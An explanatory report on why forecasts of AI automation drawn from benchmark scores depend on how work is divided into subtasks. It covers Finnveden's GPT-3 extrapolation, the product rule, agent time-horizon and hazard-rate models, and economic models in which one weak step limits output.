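# Why forecasts of automation from AI benchmarks depend on how work is divided into subtasks

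## How a benchmark score becomes a forecast of automation

Forecasts of automation by artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will be able to do work that people now do. Much of the evidence for them comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. Because a score only measures how well a system did on those problems, forecasters need a way to get from scores to predictions about work. They usually split the work into parts and ask whether AI can already do something at least as hard as each part. The answer depends a good deal on how they split the work.

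In this report, a task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as a report, a working program or a published article. A task is automated when AI completes it to a usable standard and no human does any part of it. A subtask is a part of a task that the forecaster treats as a unit when judging difficulty or success. A decomposition is a way of dividing a task into subtasks, and its grain is how finely it divides the task.

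### Test questions and paid work

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, define a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a research community adopts as a shared framework for comparing methods. The metric summarizes a system's many answers as one number. One question in SuperGLUE, a language benchmark from 2019, gives a short passage about Barq's root beer and asks whether the drink is a Pepsi product (it isn't). Another gives the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and asks whether the more likely cause is that the sun was rising or that someone had cut the grass. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, assembled eight sets of questions of about this size and averaged the eight scores with equal weights, because they had no fair criterion for weighting them differently.

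A benchmark score is useful to a forecaster only if it reflects some ability wider than answering the benchmark's own questions. Whether it does is a question of construct validity. Raji and colleagues doubt the construct validity of benchmarks that claim to measure general abilities. They think these benchmarks look like samples of convenience, which teams built from whatever data was available and without a theory of the ability in question.

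Wang and colleagues chose the tasks in SuperGLUE more deliberately. They wanted problems that most college-educated English speakers could solve, so they excluded tasks that required specialist knowledge, such as those using medical notes. They required an automatic metric that agreed with human judgment, which ruled out some kinds of writing. They also preferred simple input and output formats, so that researchers could run one general model on every task. These rules are sensible for comparing models, but they exclude much of the work people are paid to do.

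Forecasters have since adopted three other tools that are more directly related to work. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database, describes each occupation by a list of task statements. Exposure rates how far AI could do or speed up a listed task, whether or not it does so in practice. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. With all three, forecasters still have to decide how to divide the work. O*NET alone offers four levels of detail. Its online overview links more than 19,000 task statements to over 2,000 detailed work activities, which are grouped into 325 intermediate activities and then into 41 generalized ones.

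### Finnveden's extrapolation of GPT-3

The problem of how to split work into subtasks was first stated explicitly in December 2020, in a discussion of GPT-3, a now long-obsolete language model that OpenAI had released that year. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported benchmark results for eight models of different sizes. The models worked "few-shot", meaning that the researchers put a handful of solved examples into the prompt and did no further training for the test.

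Lukas Finnveden, who works on AI forecasting, took those eight sets of results and extended them to models that did not yet exist, in a post called *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. He began by rescaling each score so that random guessing counted as 0 and the best achievable performance as 1:

rescaled score = (accuracy − random accuracy) / (maximum accuracy − random accuracy)

He then plotted the rescaled scores against each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, and fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves. Earlier work had shown that loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power, so he could estimate the cost of training a model to reach a given score. Near-optimal scores seemed to require at least a thousand times more computation, or about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought developers would more likely than not reach them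 with 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more computation. Better hardware and software might lower the cost of that much to between $1 billion and $10 billion within a decade.

This part of the exercise has held up fairly well. Finnveden (2023) collected the post, under the same title, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, with two follow-ups that added newer models to the graphs. GPT-4's average fell on the trend, though he had its results on only four of the benchmarks. It scored above the curve on grade-school science and below it on pronouns and on reading with arithmetic. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*, a broader test of the same idea by the research group Epoch AI, reports that computing power predicts aggregate scores moderately well and scores on individual benchmark tasks less well.

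Finnveden also considered what the scores would mean for work, but he had no trend to extrapolate for that question. He expected that a system with near-optimal scores could "quite easily" be adapted to many specific jobs in which each interaction is short, such as customer service, personal assistance (booking venues, sending routine emails) and research assistance (finding citations, spotting errors in code). He did not expect it to automate most economic activity, and he said that no score on these benchmarks would be much direct evidence about the ability to form longer-term plans.

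### A benchmark-builder objects

In the comments under the post, Julian Michael, a researcher in natural language processing who co-authored the SuperGLUE benchmark, said that he took benchmark trends "with a big grain of salt" as a sign of automation potential. His reasons came largely from watching models beat benchmarks.

A "human-level" score on a language benchmark means that a model matches the average of the people who supply the reference answers. These people work in isolation, with no business purpose to settle doubtful cases, and they often disagree. At that level, the dataset can no longer distinguish between good models, and the score does not show that a model is as reliable as a person who knows what the answer is for. By late 2020, Google's T5 model had reached about human level on SuperGLUE after further training on the benchmark's own examples, and Michael saw nothing transformative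 in the result.

One precedent is the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text from the 1980s in which linguists marked the grammatical structure of every sentence. Researchers hoped that a model able to reproduce the markings would give them a foundation for language understanding. Models' error rates eventually fell below the estimated error rate of the markings themselves. By then it was clear that nobody quite knew what to do with the output, because a model that can mark a sentence's structure correctly can't necessarily use that structure.

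Michael also claimed that knowing exactly what we want, and being able to write it down, is more or less what it takes to automate something with ordinary software, so machine learning would add less than the scores suggested. This is his weakest argument. Finnveden replied that machine learning needs only that we recognise success when we see it. For example, models can spot a bird in a photograph even though people cannot write down the rules for doing so. Later developments have supported Finnveden on this point. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* discusses an older forecast that rested on the same premise, that computers can do only what a programmer can specify, and concludes that deep learning proved it wrong within a decade. According to Epoch AI, clear specifications still help because they make it easier to train a model by rewarding success.

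Finnveden and Michael also disagreed about how hard benchmark questions are compared with ordinary work. Finnveden supposed that 90% on most benchmarks would correspond to at least 99% in everyday interactions, because benchmark-makers select for difficult and ambiguous items. Michael replied that they select for ease of use and room to improve. The SuperGLUE paper partly supports both views. Wang and colleagues looked for tasks beyond the best systems of the day but rejected proposals whose formats were too complex, so the questions they kept were small but hard for their size.

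### The procedure

When pressed to explain how he got from benchmark scores to jobs, Finnveden said he would judge whether AI can automate a task by going through its subtasks and asking whether each seems easier or harder than the benchmark tasks that models have more or less solved. He meant this method for few-shot results in particular, because a model that trains on thousands of examples from one benchmark can learn tricks that work only on that benchmark. A model that sees a few dozen examples has less chance to do this, so its successes are closer to a fair sample of what it can do. He conceded that people are bad at judging which questions are hard for a language model, but thought they should at least overestimate the difficulty as often as they underestimate it.

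Read strictly, this is a weakest-link rule. Let *d*(*s*) be the judged difficulty of a subtask *s*, and let *B* be the difficulty of the hardest benchmark questions that AI has solved. A decomposition *D* then passes if

max *d*(*s*) ≤ *B*, taken over every *s* in *D*.

The formula makes it easy to see where the decomposition gets in. Leaving a subtask off the list can turn a fail into a pass and can never do the reverse. Cutting one hard subtask into several small ones can also turn a fail into a pass, because each piece may come in under *B* although the original did not. Even if a forecaster's comparisons of single questions are unbiased, as Finnveden hoped, nothing protects the verdict from an omission. (How separate chances of failure add up over many subtasks is a further matter, and a question of arithmetic.)

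Finnveden himself noted that the procedure presupposes a way of splitting up the work, and he counted working out "what subtask the model should currently be trying to answer" as one of the pieces. Real work can be divided in many ways, and the procedure doesn't specify which to use. Whichever division the forecaster picks will also probably leave out the job of choosing the next subtask, which means deciding, given what has happened so far, what to attempt now, whether the last step is really finished, and whether the plan should change. Choosing a better level of detail doesn't fix this, because a list of fifty small steps can leave out that job as easily as a list of five large ones.

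Finnveden's other two difficulties concern training. Some work differs more than other work from predicting internet text, the task the model was trained on, and a forecaster should allow for the extra training this work needs. The number and quality of examples also differ. A benchmark prompt might show a model 50 examples in exactly the format of the question, while a company automating a process might have 5,000 that resemble the case at hand but don't quite match it, and he did not know how to compare the two. More data or better training reduces both difficulties. But even a forecaster who knew exactly how every model would do on every question would still face the problem of how to split the work into subtasks.

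### Two lists for one journalist

Michael's best example was journalism. In the GPT-3 paper, researchers showed people news articles about 200 words long and asked which ones a model had written. People identified deliberately bad machine-written articles about 86% of the time. They were right about 52% of the time with articles from the largest GPT-3 model, and guessing would give 50%. A reader could naturally conclude from this result that a machine could now do a reporter's job.

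Michael answered that the reporter's job is to report the news, and that producing an article that looks human-written is a small part of it. Someone has to decide what is newsworthy, whom to contact, what to ask them, which sources to trust on which points and when to withhold a name. The reporter also builds relationships with sources over years, and the newspaper is accountable for the result. Michael could not see how to turn all this into input-output pairs for training a model without more or less reproducing everything a person takes in and does.

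Finnveden's procedure can use two different lists of subtasks for this job. Suppose models have solved the benchmarks of 2020, and a local reporter is covering a council's decision to award a building contract. The first list below divides the work by the text the reporter handles, and the second divides it by the decisions the reporter makes. The verdicts are illustrative.

| Subtask | Closest benchmark material in 2020 | Verdict |
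|---|---|---|
| **List by text** | | |
| Pull names, dates and sums out of the council's documents | Reading comprehension | Easier |
| Work out whom "he" refers to in a quoted statement | Pronoun resolution | Easier |
| Check that each sentence of the draft follows from the documents | Textual entailment | Similar |
| Write 200 words from the notes | GPT-3's news-article test | Similar |
| **List by decision** | | |
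| Decide that the contract is the story, among a dozen agenda items | None | Harder |
| Decide whom to call and what to ask | None | Harder |
| Judge how far to believe the losing bidder | None | Harder |
| Decide whether to publish or make another call | None | Harder |
| Write 200 words from the notes | GPT-3's news-article test | Similar |

Judged by the first list, the job is ready for automation, but judged by the second, it fails at four places out of five. A forecaster could write down either list in good faith, since both fairly describe the same afternoon's work. The list by text is partly right, because Michael granted that without the awkward parts, the job is paraphrasing other people's printed reports, which was already easy to automate. But the list assumes that the relevant documents are already on the desk, and somebody had to decide that they were relevant.

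Dividing the second list more finely can make its subtasks pass, but the finer list leaves out a difficult part of the work. "Decide whom to call" could become four subtasks: list everyone the documents name, mark those who attended the meeting, mark those with a reason to object, and find their telephone numbers. Each now looks like a reading-comprehension question and passes. But suppose the losing bidder mentions on the phone that the council changed the terms after the deadline. The reporter should then drop the remaining calls and look for the original terms. No item on the finer list covers that change of plan, and the difficulty now lies in choosing between subtasks.

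An official list does not settle the matter either. O*NET OnLine's *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists* gives its highest importance rating, 96, to reporting news stories for publication or broadcast, a single entry that could cover either of the lists above. The occupation's tasks, which the careers site Virginia Career VIEW reprints under the same title, also include choosing what to cover. Journalists examine news items to determine topics, "or obtain assignments from editorial staff members". That alternative matters a great deal for a forecast, because if an editor assigns the stories, choosing them belongs to a different job, and the journalist's list looks easier even though no one has automated the choice.

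Finnveden agreed completely that high benchmark scores would not be enough to automate journalism or the other jobs Michael had mentioned (management, accounting and engineering), even with GPT-3 scaled up a millionfold. His claim was about smaller tasks, such as personal assistance or a plain-language interface to software. He thought a system could handle these by answering questions no harder than the benchmark's, such as whether a customer is asking for a cheeseburger.

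Customer service also includes the missing subtask. As Michael described it, a customer-service system must at every turn either take an action in the company's software or ask the customer what they meant, and then carry what it learned into later turns. Each question along the way may be easy, but knowing which one to ask is a separate ability, which SuperGLUE could not test because it supplied every question.

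### What the dates still tell a forecaster

Finnveden's fallback argument claims less than the procedure and is harder to refute. If someone from the future told him that models would reach near-optimal performance on some benchmark in 2022, with fewer than 100 examples, he would expect faster AI progress in general than if the date were 2032. Hearing the same about dozens of benchmarks would shift his expectations substantially. The argument applies to any task, because completing one is some evidence about the chance of completing another, but benchmarks are the tasks on which people keep records.

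Michael saw no more connection between SuperGLUE and transformative AI than between the Penn Treebank and transformative AI. That seems too strong, since he also expected benchmark scores and the productivity gains from machine learning to keep rising together, and two things that rise together for related reasons carry some information about each other. But the fallback cannot date the automation of a particular job. It moves the whole forecast earlier or later without showing whether the reporter's job will be automated before the call-centre worker's. Later writers on benchmarks have been similarly wary. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which tries to put many benchmarks on a common footing, acknowledges that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without improving it across the board, and that benchmarks rarely aim to capture the complexities of the real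 world. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and recommends treating mixed collections of test problems as loose orderings of milestones and not extending trend lines at all.

In early 2021 Asya Bergal summarised Finnveden's post for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. She asked for more attempts, as his procedure required, to break valuable tasks into sets of benchmark performances that would be enough to automate them. She also thought it plausible that automation would arrive discontinuously, with much of it happening only once a fairly general system existed. The missing subtask would be one reason to expect that. If AI can't choose what to do next in the work of the reporter, the call-centre worker or the research assistant, then years of progress on the other subtasks will automate little, and progress on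 that one could make many jobs automatable at about the same time.

Something like this may have happened in programming. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* recalls a jump around the time of GPT-4, when models became able to do the easier question-answering and language exercises. The speaker also recalls a more recent jump, when coding agents started "to just work" and could solve problems that benchmark-makers had thought hard. A coding agent runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next command itself. The benchmarks Finnveden was extrapolating in 2020 did not include that choice.

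## The arithmetic of combining subtasks

Finnveden's procedure compares subtasks with solved benchmarks one at a time. A task can still fail if every subtask is easy, because small chances of failure accumulate. The total chance of failure depends on the number of subtasks, which depends on how the forecaster divided the work.

### The product rule

Suppose a task has *n* subtasks and an AI system completes each with probability *p*. Suppose also that the outcomes are independent, so that success on one subtask doesn't change the odds on another, and that a single failure ruins the task. Then

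chance of completing the task = *p*ⁿ.

Setting this equal to a target success rate *s* and solving for *n* gives the number of subtasks the system can string together at that rate:

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

At *p* = 0.99, the system gets through about 69 subtasks half the time, and at *p* = 0.999, about 693. On a benchmark of single steps, this tenfold gain would appear as a rise of less than one percentage point. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula under the same assumptions and argues that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

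When subtasks differ in difficulty, the probability of completing the whole task is the product of their separate probabilities rather than *p*ⁿ. Ten subtasks with a 90% chance of success each give 35% for the whole task. Nine at 99% and one at 9% have the same average but give 8%. Equal probabilities produce the highest product for any given average, so a forecaster who uses an average benchmark score as *p* will be too optimistic whenever the subtasks vary in difficulty.

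*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) cites some direct evidence for the rule from MATH², a benchmark whose problems each combine several skills from an older mathematics benchmark. Its builders found that solve rates fell to roughly the product of the rates for the separate skills.

### What the grain changes

Suppose a task takes a skilled person eight hours and an AI system completes it 43% of the time. One forecaster divides it into eight one-hour subtasks and finds that the system succeeds on each 90% of the time. Another divides it into two halves and finds a 65.6% success rate on each. Multiplying the subtask success rates gives 43% in both cases. But if the forecasters instead count the subtasks on which the system scores above 80%, the first counts all eight and the second counts none.

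| How the forecaster cuts the task | Success on each subtask | Subtasks above 80% | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of four hours | 65.6% | 0 of 2 | 43% |
| Four of two hours | 81% | 4 of 4 | 43% |
| Eight of one hour | 90% | 8 of 8 | 43% |
| 480 of one minute | 99.8% | 480 of 480 | 43% |

The system and the work are the same in every row. With a stricter pass mark, the forecaster only has to cut the task into more pieces before all of it passes. At 99%, 84 equal pieces of just under six minutes each are enough.

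Multiplying subtask success rates can give a reliable forecast only if the forecaster knows how many subtasks of the tested size the job contains. If a system scores 99% on some kind of question, multiplying gives it a 50% chance of completing a job made of 69 such questions, but a 0.1% chance if the job is made of 690. The forecaster can't tell from the benchmark score which count is right.

The table also assumes that dividing the task doesn't change how the AI works on it, but the AI's chance of success can change when it is given the subtasks separately. Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025) write in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* that decomposition helps when the product of the chances of success on the separate subtasks exceeds the chance on the undivided task. They expect this to happen because a prompt about one subtask contains less irrelevant material. In that case,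 though, whoever divided the task has already done some of the work.

### Adding the choice of the next subtask

Ten subtasks at 98% give 82% for the whole. Suppose the forecaster notices that the list leaves out choosing what to do next, and adds it as an eleventh item at 95%. The total drops only to 78%. But the system has to choose before every subtask, so the 95% applies ten times:

(0.98 × 0.95)¹⁰ ≈ 49%.

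Perfect execution would raise this only to 60%. The 95% is an assumption.

Choosing the next step also differs from the listed subtasks because it depends on how they turned out. Hsiao and colleagues give the example of booking a trip, where an experienced traveller arranges flights, then a hotel, then restaurants. They note that even with this sequence, someone must track progress, remember what has changed, act, and check that each step is finished before starting another. A system that reserves a table before confirming the flight may have to undo the reservation, even if it made the reservation correctly.

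The results of subtasks can also change the list of subtasks, as the losing bidder's remark did for the reporter. The product rule requires *n* to be known before the work begins, but here *n* depends partly on the choices made along the way. Even a poor choice that doesn't ruin the work can turn a ten-subtask job into a fifteen-subtask one. At 98% per subtask, the added subtasks alone lower the chance of success from 82% to 74%.

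### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a model that doesn't require anyone to count subtasks, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He used data from METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on software tasks and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. Ord supposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning a fixed chance of fatal failure for each minute that a person would need. Its success rate then decays with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays with time:

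S(*t*) = 0.5^(*t* / *T*),

where *t* is the length of the task in human time and *T* is the agent's 50% time horizon, or half-life. Doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing Monday's and Tuesday's.

In this model, dividing a task into subtasks doesn't change its difficulty. A 60-minute task is as hard as six ten-minute tasks, or as one 20-minute task plus forty one-minute tasks, if the agent must complete them all. The model also lets us calculate one horizon from another. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. If horizons keep doubling at a steady pace, the 99% horizon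 should therefore reach a given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does.

The half-life has an advantage over a list of subtasks because METR scores whole tasks. If an agent chooses the wrong thing to do and never recovers, the task counts as a failure, so the hazard rate includes errors of choice as well as errors of execution. But the rate reflects only tasks of the lengths tested, so a forecast for longer tasks assumes that choosing what to do gets no harder as tasks get longer.

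### Task length as a count of subtasks

Under a later interpretation of the half-life, the time a task takes a human expert is a noisy proxy for the number of somewhat challenging subtasks it contains, because each thing the expert has to know or work out adds time. There is no obvious reason why an agent's chance of failure should depend directly on human time, which is not the time the agent takes. Longer tasks draw more subtasks from a common pool, and the hazard rate is the share of that pool that the agent fails. When that share is small, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the share, measured in subtasks, so halving the share doubles the horizon.

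On this account, steady exponential growth in time horizons means the share of failed subtasks is shrinking exponentially. One possible reason is that developers keep supplying more examples relevant to those subtasks. If so, progress in software might not carry over to medicine or negotiation, where the subtasks are different and relevant examples are scarcer. This explanation is a guess and doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

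Long tasks may be easier than expected from their number of subtasks, because they may contain more repetition or more alternative routes to the goal. But they also require orchestration, which means devising a sequence of subtasks and adapting it along the way, and this may be systematically harder when the task is longer. The effect could be large. Suppose an agent executes each subtask correctly 98% of the time and makes each choice correctly 99% of the time, so that it completes a ten-subtask task 74% of the time. The half-life model predicts a 55% success rate for a task twice as long. If the longer task also lowers the accuracy of each choice to 95%, the agent completes it only 24% of the time.

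In METR's own data, difficulty for AI does not rise steadily with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to the time humans take, using results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If length were proportional to the number of equally risky subtasks, a 30-minute task would be far riskier than a 3-minute one.

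### Tests of the constant hazard

As evidence, Ord showed that one-parameter exponential curves fitted the success rates of six agents about as well as METR's two-parameter curves. He called for formal tests. He also noticed that human success rates fell more slowly than the model predicts. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at twelve hours, but their actual success rate at that length was above 20%.

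Holmes and Schmitt tested the exponential on 50 problems from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematics and programming. They measured difficulty by the five fastest recorded human solutions and grouped the problems for each AI system into six bins. The median fit across 22 systems was good (an R² of 0.92, where 1 is perfect), and for GPT-5.4 it was 0.994. For GPT-5.1 it was only 0.47, and Holmes and Schmitt had no clear explanation. Six points are easy to fit, and they had to drop any bin in which a system solved nothing. They also point out that a Project Euler problem often depends on one mathematical insight rather than a long chain of similar steps, so the result supports the shape of the curve more than the proposed cause.

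By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits another researcher's reanalysis of METR's data using the Weibull distribution, which adds a parameter *k* for how the hazard changes:

S(*t*) = exp(−(*t* / λ)^*k*).

With *k* = 1 the hazard is constant, and with *k* below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. An agent that has completed the early part of a task would therefore be less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start.

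The choice of curve matters most for reliable automation. For an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about seven minutes, while a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 implies about 25 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and implies a 99% horizon some twenty times longer. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% are deeply uncertain. Forecasters can't resolve this uncertainty by choosing the best-fitting curve, because the curves diverge only where data are thin.

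### Unequal tasks can mimic a falling hazard

A falling curve of this kind may not describe what happens inside any task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half, with a constant hazard within each task. On average, it succeeds on 55% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same half-life, that rate would imply 9% success on eight-hour tasks. The actual average is 25%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the tasks with the longer half-life.

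Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao (2026) proved it in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showing that if task difficulty can vary freely, a Weibull curve with *k* below 1 is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard, mixed tasks of different difficulty, and recovered a *k* of 0.53, close to the value reported for real agents. The 2026 estimates are therefore good evidence against a single half-life for all tasks, but they don't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

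### Fixed failures and random failures

The same ambiguity affects the word "failure". Suppose an agent completes half of all tasks that have 34 subtasks. It may have a 2% chance of failing each subtask every time it tries (0.98³⁴ is about 50%). Or it may always fail certain kinds of subtask, which make up 2% of the pool, and never fail any others. About half of all 34-subtask tasks will, by chance, include at least one subtask of these kinds. Both cases give the same formula, success curve and time horizon.

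Forecasts of automation depend on whether failures are random or fixed. If they are random, four attempts at a 50% task will produce at least one success 94% of the time, so a user who can recognise a correct result is already close to having the task automated. If they are fixed, the agent fails at the same subtasks every time, and repeated attempts don't help. But jobs without those subtasks can be automated now, and the rest may become automatable together when developers fix a single weakness. This is consistent with Bergal's suggestion that automation could arrive discontinuously. When failures are fixed, an average hazard rate is also a poor guide to a particular job, because what matters is whether the job contains a subtask the agent can't do. Choosing what to do next could be such a subtask in some jobs but not in others.

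When an agent completes half the tasks of a given length, repeated runs can show whether it always solves some of them and never solves the others, or has an independent 50% chance on every attempt. Two attempts at the same task will both succeed 50% of the time in the first case and 25% of the time in the second.

Real agents' failures are partly fixed and partly random. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. That share would have been about 60% if the runs were independent and the time a task takes humans fully determined the odds of success. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of delegated work that requires software tools, rerunning the same model on the same task changed the outcome in 21.4% of pairs. The figure would be zero if every outcome were fixed and 50% if every outcome were a coin toss. A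 mix in which about 43% of tasks were coin tosses and the rest were fixed would produce the observed 21.4%. Retrying should therefore help with many tasks but not with many others. Neither result shows that a particular subtask causes the repeated failures, since a task can also fail every time because all of it is hard.

Zhao used METR's repeated runs to estimate how the hazard changes within tasks and found no evidence that it declines. For several of the strongest models it seemed to rise, but the rise disappeared in the newer task set when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. These estimates also depend on the doubtful assumption that the beginning of a long task is as easy as a short task.

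### The same subtask inside a longer task

Zhao tested this assumption with chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the last result by one listed number and adds another. Each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. A second small model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when 48 more followed. The largest cause Zhao could isolate was the longer list of numbers in the prompt, which for Qwen added only 144 tokens.

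A similar effect occurs with separate tasks and much stronger models. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in three attempts out of three, then put several into one prompt. Claude Opus 5's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell by about 7 percentage points when it received ten at once. The models reasoned less about each question when given several. In a typical case, the fitted trend implies that each of ten questions gets a little under 30% of the reasoning it would get alone. The models still answered questions that need little reasoning, but failed more often on those that need a lot. Each model failed largely the same questions whatever the size of the group, but these questions differed between models. The failures are therefore partly predictable for a given model,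 but testing questions one at a time would not reveal them.

The product rule assumes that failures are independent and that *p* is the same inside the task as on the benchmark, but these experiments show *p* falling. Correlation between failures can raise or lower the chance of completing the whole task. With eight subtasks at 90% each, that chance is 43% if failures are independent, 90% if they always occur together and 20% if no two ever do.

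### Recovery from errors

The assumption that one error ruins everything is the least realistic for an agent that can run a program, read the error message and try again. If it notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors, its effective success rate on a subtask becomes

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

With *p* = 0.99 and *r* = 0.9, the success rate per subtask after corrections is 0.999, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 subtasks to 693. Catching and fixing nine errors in ten therefore extends the horizon as much as making a tenth as many errors. Ord took the good fit of his original model as a sign that the agents of early 2025 were poor at correcting their errors. Sinha and colleagues also found that some models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Recovery is closely tied to choosing the next subtask, because the agent has to recognize that the last one isn't finished and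 go back to it.

Another method leaves less to the agent's judgement. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle to a separate call to a language model, and repeated the call until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

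*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

At 99% accuracy per call, requiring a four-vote lead for each move would give about a 99% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake. Without voting, the chance is effectively zero. Meyerson and colleagues' system completed more than a million steps with no errors. Voting works only where the right answer is more common than any wrong one, so it removes random errors but can entrench errors the model makes consistently. Someone also has to divide the work into steps small enough to vote on. Meyerson and colleagues took that division as given, and describe finding the best one automatically as an open question.

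## Economic models in which the order of steps matters

An AI system's success rate does not settle which work a firm will give it. The firm can also divide a task between AI and people, pay someone to check the AI's output, and ask for another attempt when the output is wrong. Economists model this as a decision about costs. Their models differ mainly in how the parts of the work depend on each other, and so they draw different conclusions from the same list of parts that AI can do. (Economists call the entries on such a list tasks, even when they are parts of a larger piece of work.)

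### Adding up separate tasks

In the standard model, production is a list of independent tasks, and a firm gives each one to labour or to machines, whichever is cheaper. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, used this model to estimate how far AI would raise US total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over ten years. He relied on a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that for small changes the total gain is roughly the share of costs affected times the average saving:

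productivity gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × average cost saving.

Existing exposure ratings put the first number at 19.9%, weighting tasks by pay. A study of computer vision suggested that firms could profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks within the decade. In early experiments AI cut the labour cost of a task by 27% on average, or about 14.4% of its whole cost, since labour makes up a little over half. Multiplying these gives

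0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

a gain of 0.66% over ten years. The first two factors alone reduce the affected work to 4.6% of the total.

The inputs describe the AI systems of 2023, and other reasonable choices give very different answers. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) mentions that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his figure.

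Even with better inputs, the sum assumes that the saving on each task does not depend on what happens to the others, so reordering the tasks cannot change the total. How finely the list divides the work can still change it, because raters may judge a task unexposed as a whole but mostly exposed once it is divided. Work missing from the list adds nothing to the total, even if AI can do it.

### When one weak step limits the whole

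Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In Kremer's model, output is the product of the quality of every task. Leaving out capital,

output = *B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ,

where each *q* runs from 0 to 1 and *B* is the output when every task is perfect. This is the product rule again, with quality in place of the chance of success. A task of zero quality ruins everything, and improving one task is worth more when the others are good. Suppose a firm raises the last of five tasks from 0.8 to 1. If the other four are also at 0.8, output rises by 8% of its maximum, and if they are at 0.99, it rises by 19%. David Autor applied the idea to automation in a 2015 passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes: when computers make some steps more reliable or cheaper,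 the steps that people still do become more valuable.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's time to this model. A worker has a fixed number of hours, and when a machine takes over one task, those hours go to the tasks that remain. Suppose a job has three tasks, the worker has six hours, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Working alone, the worker spends two hours on each task and produces 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If a free machine takes over one task and does it at quality 1, the worker can spend three hours on each of the other two. Output rises to 1 × 3 × 3 = 9, even though the machine does its task half as well as the worker did.

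Now suppose each machine costs 20 units of output. At quality 3, one machine leaves the firm with 27 − 20 = 7, which is less than it has with none. Two machines leave it with 3 × 3 × 6 − 40 = 14. If machine quality improves smoothly, this firm buys nothing until quality reaches about 2.8, and then buys two machines at once. Gans and Goldfarb find more generally that automation decisions are discrete and can come in bundles. They also find that a worker's income can rise under partial automation, because the remaining bottleneck tasks gain value. They conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement if they add up scores for separate tasks.

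Jones and Tonetti use a milder form of dependence, in which a bad task limits output without destroying it. Leaving out a general productivity term, output is

*Y* = (Σ *α*ᵢ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1,

where *Y*ᵢ is the amount done of task *i*, *α*ᵢ is its weight, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Take ten tasks of equal weight with σ at one half, and let machines do unlimited amounts of some of them while the rest stay fixed. With five unlimited tasks, output doubles. With nine, it rises tenfold and stops there. The limit disappears only when the tenth task goes too.

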